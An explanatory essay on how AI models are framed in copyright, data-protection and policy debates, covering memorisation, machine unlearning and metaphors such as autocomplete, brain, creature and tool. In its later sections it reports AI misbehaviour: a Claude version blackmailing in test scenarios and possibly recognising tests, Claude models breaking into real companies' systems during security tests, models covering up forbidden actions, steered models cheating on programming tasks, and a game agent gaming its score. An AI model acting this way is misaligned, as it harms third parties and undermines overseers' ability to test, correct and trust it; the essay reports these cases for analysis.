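On this definition, memorisation happens during training, and a chatbot that recites a song only reveals that the model has memorised it. A company can add a filter to stop the chatbot reciting the song, but the filter doesn't change the model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of that work under copyright law. They don't claim that all learning is memorisation, and they attribute how much a model memorises to choices its developers make in training.

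"Memorisation" sounds like a comparison between a model and a student preparing for an exam. Lemley and Cooper call the word unfortunate for this reason, but insist it is a technical term, not a metaphor. OpenAI told the Munich court that researchers use it only for a model's ability to generate text identical to its training data. The two sides therefore largely agree about what can be observed but disagree about whether to call it storage.

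Some critics argue that recovering a work from a model doesn't show that the model contains it. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the Munich judges stretched "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence in Munich concerned outputs, and that the judges had to assume what it showed about the parameters.

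The objection has some force, because nobody showed the court which weights held which song. Even if MLP layers work partly like a memory, researchers can't point to a lyric in them as they could to a file on a disk. But an output can be good evidence of what the weights contain, even if nobody knows which weights store it. A user who gets a long and unusual text from a short question has supplied almost none of the information in it, unlike someone who writes out a novel using the alphabet.

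The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues instead that a model is a neutral tool and that users who prompt it to produce protected text should bear most of the responsibility. Developers would have to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates from the training data and filtering outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject comparing models to general-purpose copying devices such as video recorders. A video recorder copies whatever its owner puts in, whereas a model is better at producing some texts than others because of how its developers trained it.

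This argument is about who should be liable, and knowing what the weights contain can't settle it. A court could accept that a model contains a song and still decide that the developer should pay only when the model outputs the song.

### How easily must a work come out?

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will use a practical test under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law but an unsatisfying one. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including Meta and Stability AI, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

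The newsletter Writers Bloc places models "between a filing cabinet and the alphabet". In its view, whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on how hard the work is to extract. By this test, Llama 3.1 contains a copy of Harry Potter because extracting the text takes little effort. If a work takes a thousand tries to extract, the model holds only a set of ingredients.

The metaphor of ingredients understates how much such a model has stored. A passage that takes a thousand tries on average has a probability of 0.1%, so rebuilding it with the model takes about 10 more bits of information. Ordinary compression, at three bits per token, would need about 150 bits for a 50-token passage. The model therefore supplies most of the information needed to rebuild the passage, although a casual user would probably never see it. A court may have good reasons to draw the line at a thousand tries,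 but the model can still contain information about passages that take more.

The result would also depend on how a claimant is allowed to search for a copy. A new prompting technique could make a work easy to extract from weights that haven't changed for years. A filter could make the work hard to extract through a chatbot, even if anyone with the weights could still extract it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025) recommends that courts require claimants to prove memorisation of specific works by showing an infringing output. Judges would then not have to guess about the weights, but a company with good filters could win even if its model had memorised the work.

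Any test of this kind has to be applied to each work separately, because the same file of weights could be a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but not of *Sandman Slim*. A claimant's proof for one book would not establish anything about the other.

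## Can a fact or a person's data be deleted from a model?

A person can ask a company to delete their old address from its database, and the company can remove that record without changing any others. GEMA compared OpenAI's chatbot to a database, and anyone who accepts the comparison will expect that data can be deleted from a model in the same way.

Unlike a database, a model has no separate record to delete for each fact or person. Training adjusts the same weights for every text, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model lose one fact usually means changing many neurons. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in a model's parameters. These computer scientists and lawyers, including Lemley and Grimmelmann, wrote partly for policymakers who hoped such deletion was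 possible.

### A right written for records

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". According to a 2017 answer in the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, the right applies when the organisation no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws consent, or when they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 65 Right of rectification and erasure*, also includes data processed in any other way that breaks the regulation. *How does the right to erasure apply to children?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator, emphasises that people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks keep the right as adults.

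The proposal dates from a time when social networks were growing fast. DW's *Forget me* (2012) presented it alongside big changes in internet use, with many hundreds of millions of people on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. A social network can delete a profile much as the clerk deletes a row, so the database metaphor fitted well.

It fitted search engines less well. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people could ask Google to remove links about them from its results, even if the pages stayed online. In a 2019 ruling, as Bogen and colleagues read it, Google had to hide such results from users in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. European law therefore treated hiding information as a kind of forgetting years before ChatGPT. A company can ask for the same treatment by comparing its model to a search engine, while someone who sees the model as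 a database will ask for deletion.

### Where is Mia Müller?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Data Protection Commissioner of the German state of Hamburg, concludes that language models store no personal data, so there is nothing in them to erase. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these refers to anyone, whereas a library card number is meant to identify one person. The model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The Commissioner regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about Mia Müller.

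The argument about tokens would also imply that a paper file contains no personal data, because its individual letters don't refer to anyone. But their order can describe someone. A model's weights also determine what is likely to follow a whole passage, not only "Mü". If a model reliably completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her real address, the address must have come mainly from the weights.

The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key recovers all of a model's training data the way the right key recovers an encrypted text. That is true, but an erasure request concerns one person's data, and a model can memorise a few texts while losing the wording of most others. The Commissioner also argues that nobody can adjust particular parameters safely, citing the version of Claude that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. That experiment used an extreme setting,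 so it is weak evidence about smaller changes.

Researchers had already extracted personal details from models, but the Commissioner doubted that this settled the legal question, for several reasons. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and checking where it came from requires training data that companies seldom publish. Extraction also usually takes a deliberate attack. European case law counts only lawful methods that don't need disproportionate effort, and an attack might fail both tests. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200, but the Commissioner replied that this covered 25 million queries and left out the team's expertise, its time, and comparing the results with nine terabytes of data. These points are weaker when a model reveals a detail in answer to an ordinary question, as happened with the song lyrics in Munich.

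In Hamburg's view, people can demand access, correction and erasure only for an AI system's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that a model that has memorised personal data could itself be personal data, even if that data was already public.

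In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected a single answer for all models. The Board agrees with Hamburg that models usually contain no separate records. But it considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that encoded information can relate to a person even when the connection isn't obvious.

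The Board therefore wants authorities to test each model. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that:

- someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- a query could produce the data, whether or not the user intended it.

When judging whether a model is anonymous, authorities should consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it, along with the method's cost and the available technology. This includes direct access to the model, so a good filter on a chatbot is not enough. Some models can't count as anonymous at all, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

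The two positions differ most when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. Hamburg would still let other companies use it. Under the EDPB's approach, an authority could order the developer to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* points out that under this kind of approach, a company building on someone else's model must check how the developer trained it if anyone could extract personal data from it. This check would take considerable effort.

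Another law firm, VISCHER, proposes a test that depends on the product. *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so the result depends on whether people are reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application. The same weights could then hold personal data in a tool for looking people up but none in a program that translates manuals. It is odd for the description to change when the file hasn't, but the test is a workable way to decide who has to act.

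### As if the model had never seen it

Researchers call attempts to make a trained model forget something "machine unlearning". Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never seen the data. Let *A*(*D*) be the result of training on a dataset *D*, and let *S* be the part to forget. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so *A* can produce many different models. In one common version of the standard, an unlearning method *U* succeeds if, for every set *T* of possible models,

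*e*^−ε ≤ *P*(*U*(*A*(*D*)) is in *T*) / *P*(*A*(*D* without *S*) is in *T*) ≤ *e*^ε

The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell an altered model from one trained without *S*. If 1% of models trained without *S* would reveal a certain address, then with ε = 0.1, between 0.90% and 1.11% of altered models may reveal it.

Retraining from scratch without *S* meets this standard exactly, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". It is usually far too expensive to repeat for every request, and requests can come with deadlines. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Developers can reduce the cost by planning ahead. They might split the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine the answers, so that most requests would require retraining only one of the ten. But Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot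 apply such methods afterwards to a model like Llama 3 405B, which Meta did not train that way.

Approximate methods change the finished weights instead. Some come with a mathematical proof, but it rests on assumptions that real training may not satisfy. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for systems that sort inputs into categories, not for models that write text.

Even when a method meets the standard, that is hard to check. An auditor would have to retrain a model to compare with the altered one, which is the expense the method was meant to avoid. A single comparison also wouldn't be enough, because two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently.

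Evaluators therefore usually prompt the altered model and look for leaks. If 1,000 random prompts produce none, the true leak rate for similar prompts could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a service answering a million such prompts a day would leak about 3,000 times a day. Someone trying to extract the data would also choose prompts meant to elicit it, rather than random ones.

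The auditor also has to decide what belongs in *S*. If a woman asks a company to remove her photographs, *S* might include family pictures with other people in them, or pictures where she is in the background.

### Removal without silence, silence without removal

Policymakers often want unlearning to control what a model outputs, but removing data doesn't guarantee that. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something very like him. The data did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World.

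Personal data raises the same problem. A model might produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user supplies someone's age and address, the model might also infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people, and there would be no record of their health to delete.

Suppressing an output can leave the information in the weights. A filter that blocks someone's name has to contain the name or some way of recognising it, so a company may need to keep personal data in order to hide it. If the name is common, the filter may also block information about other people.

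For these reasons, Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever fully satisfy the law. They want judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for a company's best efforts instead of treating unlearning as a general remedy.

### Hidden or gone?

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 25% after. Guessing would also give 25%, so the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge but stopped using it on such questions.

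In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been put through unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their evidence comes partly from inside the models, so it is more informative than asking the models more questions. But they studied a whole field of knowledge, and their findings may not apply to an address that appeared on two web pages.

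A week later, Microsoft Research published similar results from prompting. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but different questions and strategic prompts suggested they hadn't. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show the typical recovery rate.

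People who have a model's weights can also train the model further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which current unlearning methods failed after a little hostile training. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that edits features in a model's parameters, and reports that it removes concepts more precisely and reliably than earlier methods. This may still fall short of the EDPB's test, which allows only an insignificant chance of recovery.

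### Leaving the data out

A training dataset is something like a database, in that developers can search it and delete entries before training turns them into weights. The EDPB suggests several ways to make this easier, such as replacing names with fake ones, keeping a list of people who have opted out, and waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object.

The best current evidence for keeping knowledge out of the weights comes from research on dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with AE Studio, that adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use all its knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the virology group. Developers can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users.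 With four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

The researchers tried this on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. An unlearning technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little further training brought it back.

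The method makes the model a little more like a database. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and haven't tried the method on a leading model. Some knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Handling personal data this way would take a compartment for each of the millions of people whose details appear in training data, far more than the four subjects tested, and most of those people won't ask for erasure until after training.

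### Matching the method to the legal aim

Erasure law serves several aims, and a method that achieves one may do nothing for another.

| Aim | Filtering before training | Deletion by retraining | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect an objection made before training | Yes, if the developer finds all the data | Unnecessary if filtering worked | No |
| Undo the use of data without consent | Too late | Yes, at great cost | No |
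| Stop a chatbot from repeating someone's details | Helps, without a guarantee | Helps, without a guarantee | Often, but determined users may get around it |
| Stop a model from guessing private facts | Very little | Very little | Partly |
| Keep dangerous knowledge from people who have the weights | Best current option | Yes, if the developer can identify the data | Weak |

Hiding a model's output doesn't resolve a complaint that a company used someone's data without permission. If a person only wants strangers to stop seeing their address, a filter may help more than retraining, and the rulings on search engines offer some support for accepting a filter. When a chatbot makes up an accusation, there may be no training text to delete, so the company has to correct or block the output.

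Published weights limit all three methods. A developer can retrain its own model or put a filter on its own website, but neither step changes the copies that other people have already downloaded.

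## Is a model an autocomplete, a brain, a creature or a tool?

Disputes about copying and deletion depend on what a model's weights contain. In wider debates about AI policy, people call a model a very good autocomplete, a brain, a creature or just a tool. Matthijs Maas, who wrote *AI is Like…* for the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 55 such comparisons into five groups. They describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. For each one, he listed the issues it would bring to a policymaker's attention. These are some of his entries:

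| Comparison | Issues it raises |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete or stochastic parrot | Bias, imitation of intelligence, lack of true understanding, fundamental limits |
| Brain | Ideas from neuroscience, and the risk of treating AI as human |
| Organism | Messy behaviour, and how it develops and evolves |
| Animal | Who is liable for it, and whether it deserves protection |
| Tool | Reliability and engineering |
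| Product | Purchasing rules and product safety |

Different comparisons can suggest different laws. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and Maas notes that these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. Chatbots raise a similar problem in the United States, where Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court might give a chatbot's maker some of that protection if it compared the chatbot to a search engine, but would not if it treated the chatbot as creating its own content. Denying the protection could threaten the future of many AI products, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*.

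Maas argues that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a comparison as a whole, but most comparisons also imply claims that evidence can contradict. Some of the terms he lists, such as "software", are hardly metaphors, because AI is software.

### Autocomplete and parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model strings words together using statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. They also warned about the energy used in training, prejudice in training data too large for anyone to check, and the harm that fluent but meaningless text could do.

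The autocomplete comparison is literally true of a model's output, which is a probability for each possible next token. It is also true of the first stage of training, in which software adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log *P*(actual next token)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9, it falls to 0.11.

In later stages of training, developers have the model write whole answers, score them, and adjust the weights to raise the average score. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities no longer describe what a typical writer would put next. For example, if most people online get a puzzle wrong, the most likely continuation is a wrong answer, but this training rewards the right one.

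Neither kind of training implies that a system which predicts words can only imitate. To predict the token after an unfamiliar sum, a model has to work out the sum, and researchers have found that Llama 3.1 8B does addition internally to answer questions about months.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence that a model can do more than repeat what it has seen. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. There was no known proof for the model to repeat. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has verified the proof, and that human experts have read and understood it.

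A system has to be very good at choosing steps before a proof checker is of any use. If a proof took 100 steps, with only ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. So the fact that a checker lets a system throw away any number of bad attempts is a weak defence of the parrot metaphor.

Bender and colleagues' main point was about whether a model grasps the meaning of its words, which no proof can settle. Philosophers still disagree about it, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds. Bender and colleagues' warnings about bias and energy use don't depend on the answer.

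In an official 2024 paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner used a version of the autocomplete comparison to support the conclusion that language models store no personal data. Comparing a model to a parrot suggests the opposite, since a parrot repeats what it has heard. Opposing lawyers could therefore each use one of these comparisons in the same case, although Maas puts both in a single entry.

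### The brain

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a very simple model of a brain cell. Leaving out some details, the cell is either on or off, and it turns on when enough of its inputs are on:

output = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

In McCulloch and Pitts's model, a cell with two inputs and a threshold of 2 turns on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". The legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald writes in a 2022 article for The Conversation that McCulloch and Pitts wanted to explain an illusion of heat, but their model described real neurons poorly and they later abandoned it. He adds that early computer scientists found the model useful for designing logic circuits, and that names such as "neural network" remained in use.

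Artificial and living neurons still both combine many inputs and respond in a way that isn't proportional to the total. The comparison has also helped neuroscience. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe how psychologists' work on learning from rewards influenced a family of algorithms that learn from the gap between expected and actual reward. Neuroscientists later used these algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons.

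Fitzgerald looked at how Australian law journals explained neural networks between 2015 and 2021. Of nearly 50 papers, only three engaged with the mathematics beyond a general mention of statistics, and none used formulas or code. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and most of those suggested that AI systems actually replicate what minds or brains do. The review covers one country's journals and predates ChatGPT, so lawyers may explain neural networks differently now.

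He argues that such metaphors mislead judges, and his main example is *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*. In 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia allowed Stephen Thaler's patent application, which named an AI system as the inventor. Beach found, by analogy with human neurons, that the system could be considered autonomous, which supported the conclusion that it could be an inventor.

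The brain analogy is a weak reason to think a model is autonomous. A network that reads handwritten postcodes is also made of artificial neurons, and nobody would call it autonomous. Whether a system can work without direction depends on what it does when people leave it alone.

But it is hard to tell how much the metaphor affected the ruling. Justice Beach also found that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can describe either a person or a thing that performs a function. He could have reached the same result on that ground without mentioning neurons. The Full Federal Court overturned the decision in 2022 because the law required a human inventor, so the application would have failed however closely the system resembled a brain.

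### Something grown

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour looks right, but nobody chooses the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to have goals that nobody intended and to pursue them in ways that harm humanity.

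In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a talk at a conference in Berkeley, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that the shapes really are creatures. His argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. He is frightened because models increasingly behave as if they know what they are, and nobody can fully explain or predict this.

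Describing a language model as "grown" is partly accurate. No programmer writes its answers line by line, and developers often find out what a new model can do only by testing it. But the word leaves out how much developers decide, including the training text, how answers are scored and when to stop training. They can also change behaviour they dislike. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of a set of test scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Some of that improvement may appear only in tests, because the released model is good at recognising them.

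Calling a model a "creature" adds a claim about motives, and one of Clark's own examples shows why that claim needs separate evidence. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in the middle of the course and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race, even though the boat kept crashing into walls and catching fire. The program was grown, in the sense that nobody programmed the circling, but a badly chosen score is enough to explain the behavior, so there is little reason to call the program a creature.

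The evidence about motives in current models is mixed. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that they had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined. In other cases, models have tried to cover up forbidden actions. This looks more like the behaviour of something with its own aims, but training that rewards success and penalises getting caught could also produce it.

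*Evidence of meeting #20* (2025) records testimony that two executives of Conjecture, an AI safety company, gave to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on December 1, 2025. Gabriel Alfour said that AI systems are "grown, not built" and that their behaviour emerges in ways people cannot predict or control. He used this to argue for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and for international rules on the technologies that could lead to it. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, also said that researchers grow models, and he called for an international ban.

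In early 2026, David Krueger of the Université de Montréal used nearly the same phrase before the same committee, according to *Evidence of meeting #25*. He wanted countries to slow or pause AI development, if necessary by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Clark's creature metaphor led him to a milder proposal, that the public should force companies to share data on AI's effects on jobs and mental health and to publish details about models that misbehave.

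People who agree that AI is grown can want very different laws. The policies they favor depend more on how soon they expect superintelligence and whether they think anyone could control it than on that shared view. Clark speaks of taming the creature and living with it. Krueger told the committee that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that a small error in its goals could be fatal.

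The investor Ian Hogarth wrote of "God-like AI" because he felt that the usual abbreviation, AGI, didn't convey the enormity of the technology. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from a technology think tank, used his phrase in discussing how such a system might hypothetically destroy humanity. The metaphor is a poor guide to regulation because nobody can inspect a god or turn it off, whereas today's models run on chips in buildings that governments can reach.

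### Tools, products and institutions

Calling AI a tool suggests that the user is responsible for what happens, while calling it a product shifts attention to the manufacturer. At a US Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents that "they're a product", and that if a recklessly made one shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he used this argument to support a planned bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

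Product law gives courts familiar rules for harm. But Maas warns that it may not cover risks that arise during development, or harms to fundamental rights that don't look like harms to consumers. Anthropic's four break-ins happened during testing, so rules that apply only once a company sells a product would not yet have applied. A law on reckless design could cover them if it applied before release.

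Unlike a hammer, an AI agent chooses what to do next and may take hundreds of steps that its user never sees. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from people. The term allows for autonomous action without implying human-like intentions or moral responsibility. It fits less well when a system does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

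"Tool" can also describe what people want AI to become. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian committee in early 2026 that companies should build "tool AI" with a particular purpose, such as detecting cancer. He used the idea to argue for banning superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and has wide public support. He also wanted users to be liable for systems they can meaningfully control, and developers and deployers to share liability when users lack that control. Other people use the word to reassure. Clark complained that they were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool".

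In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new technology. They also think people can stay in control of AI along the way. They therefore favour making society more resilient over drastically restricting who can develop AI.

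Gary Peters, chairman of the US Senate Homeland Security Committee, made a similar comparison when he opened a hearing on November 8, 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, he placed AI among earlier innovations that had changed politics and culture to support looking to history for lessons. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used an equally ordinary baseline in a 2025 analysis summarised by Clark, with AI adding a fraction of a percentage point to GDP. The bank also considered a future in which machines produce everything people need and one in which they cause human extinction.

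The comparison with electricity draws attention to the training and rules that schools, hospitals and companies need. It is less useful for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting the technology. An AI agent could break into a hospital's computers tomorrow, even if the hospital takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that resilience would help here too, but defenders may have much less time to build it than the history of electricity suggests.

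Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues focus more on where a model's knowledge comes from. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have produced. A market price, for example, summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know in one number. On this view, the important questions are who controls the summary, what it leaves out, and whether the people who produced the information get anything in return.

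These are good questions about a chatbot that answers from its training data, and people tend to overlook them when they call the chatbot a mind. The comparison is less helpful for a system that acts, because a library doesn't send emails or break into a network. Bureaucracies do act, but through officials whom a court can question, and comparing AI with a bureaucracy leaves open whom a court would question about an AI system's actions.

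### Words with two meanings

Even people who avoid grand comparisons talk about AI using borrowed words, many of which have both an everyday and a technical meaning.

 

LaCroix and colleagues describe a practice they call "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A researcher or company uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, and outsiders hear the everyday meaning. If anybody objects, the researcher or company can say they meant the technical one.

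In everyday use, an "agent" has intentions and can be held responsible, but in AI the word can refer to a loop in which a program generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. "Reasoning" is also ambiguous. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) popularised a method of getting a model to write out intermediate steps. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'".

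LaCroix and colleagues argue that researchers are responsible for the misunderstanding, even when they don't mean to deceive, because it is so predictable, and that scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse them. They accept metaphors among experts who know the limits, but want researchers, and especially powerful companies, to use literal descriptions in public.

They examined terms, definitions and headlines but didn't test how readers understood them. Other researchers did run such experiments and found that human-like wording had little immediate effect on opinions about AI. Literal descriptions can also mislead. Someone who knew an agent only as a loop that generates text and calls software might not expect it to break into a company's network.

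Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to describe models with ordinary words for emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then found a pattern of activations for each one. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Steering the model with the "desperate" pattern made it more likely to blackmail someone or to cheat on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any emotional language in its output.

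Anthropic concludes that "desperate" names something specific and measurable, and that people who refuse to use such words may miss important behaviour. It doesn't claim that the model feels anything. McDermott's renaming test supports part of this. If the researchers had called the "afraid" pattern G0088, their measurements would have been the same, but they would have had no reason to expect it to respond to an overdose.

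The everyday word still suggests too much, because a desperate person stays desperate for a while, whereas these patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at hand. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions instead of the assistant's. Anthropic also sells the model it describes, which gives it the kind of incentive LaCroix and colleagues warn about.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends human-like words because they help with prediction. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it argues that an observer who works out an agent's goal from the first half of its actions can forecast the second half much better than one who doesn't think in terms of goals. The observer doesn't need to claim anything about what is going on in the agent's mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further,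 arguing that on many philosophical accounts, language agents can literally have beliefs and desires. If so, "belief" and "desire" are not metaphors when applied to these agents.

A word may be good enough for forecasting but not for a court. *Trilemma* acknowledges that it is often hard to establish whether an agent did something intentionally, even from its written reasoning. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors have to prove intent, a standard written for people. He encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so that they could be held responsible for harm without proof of fault.
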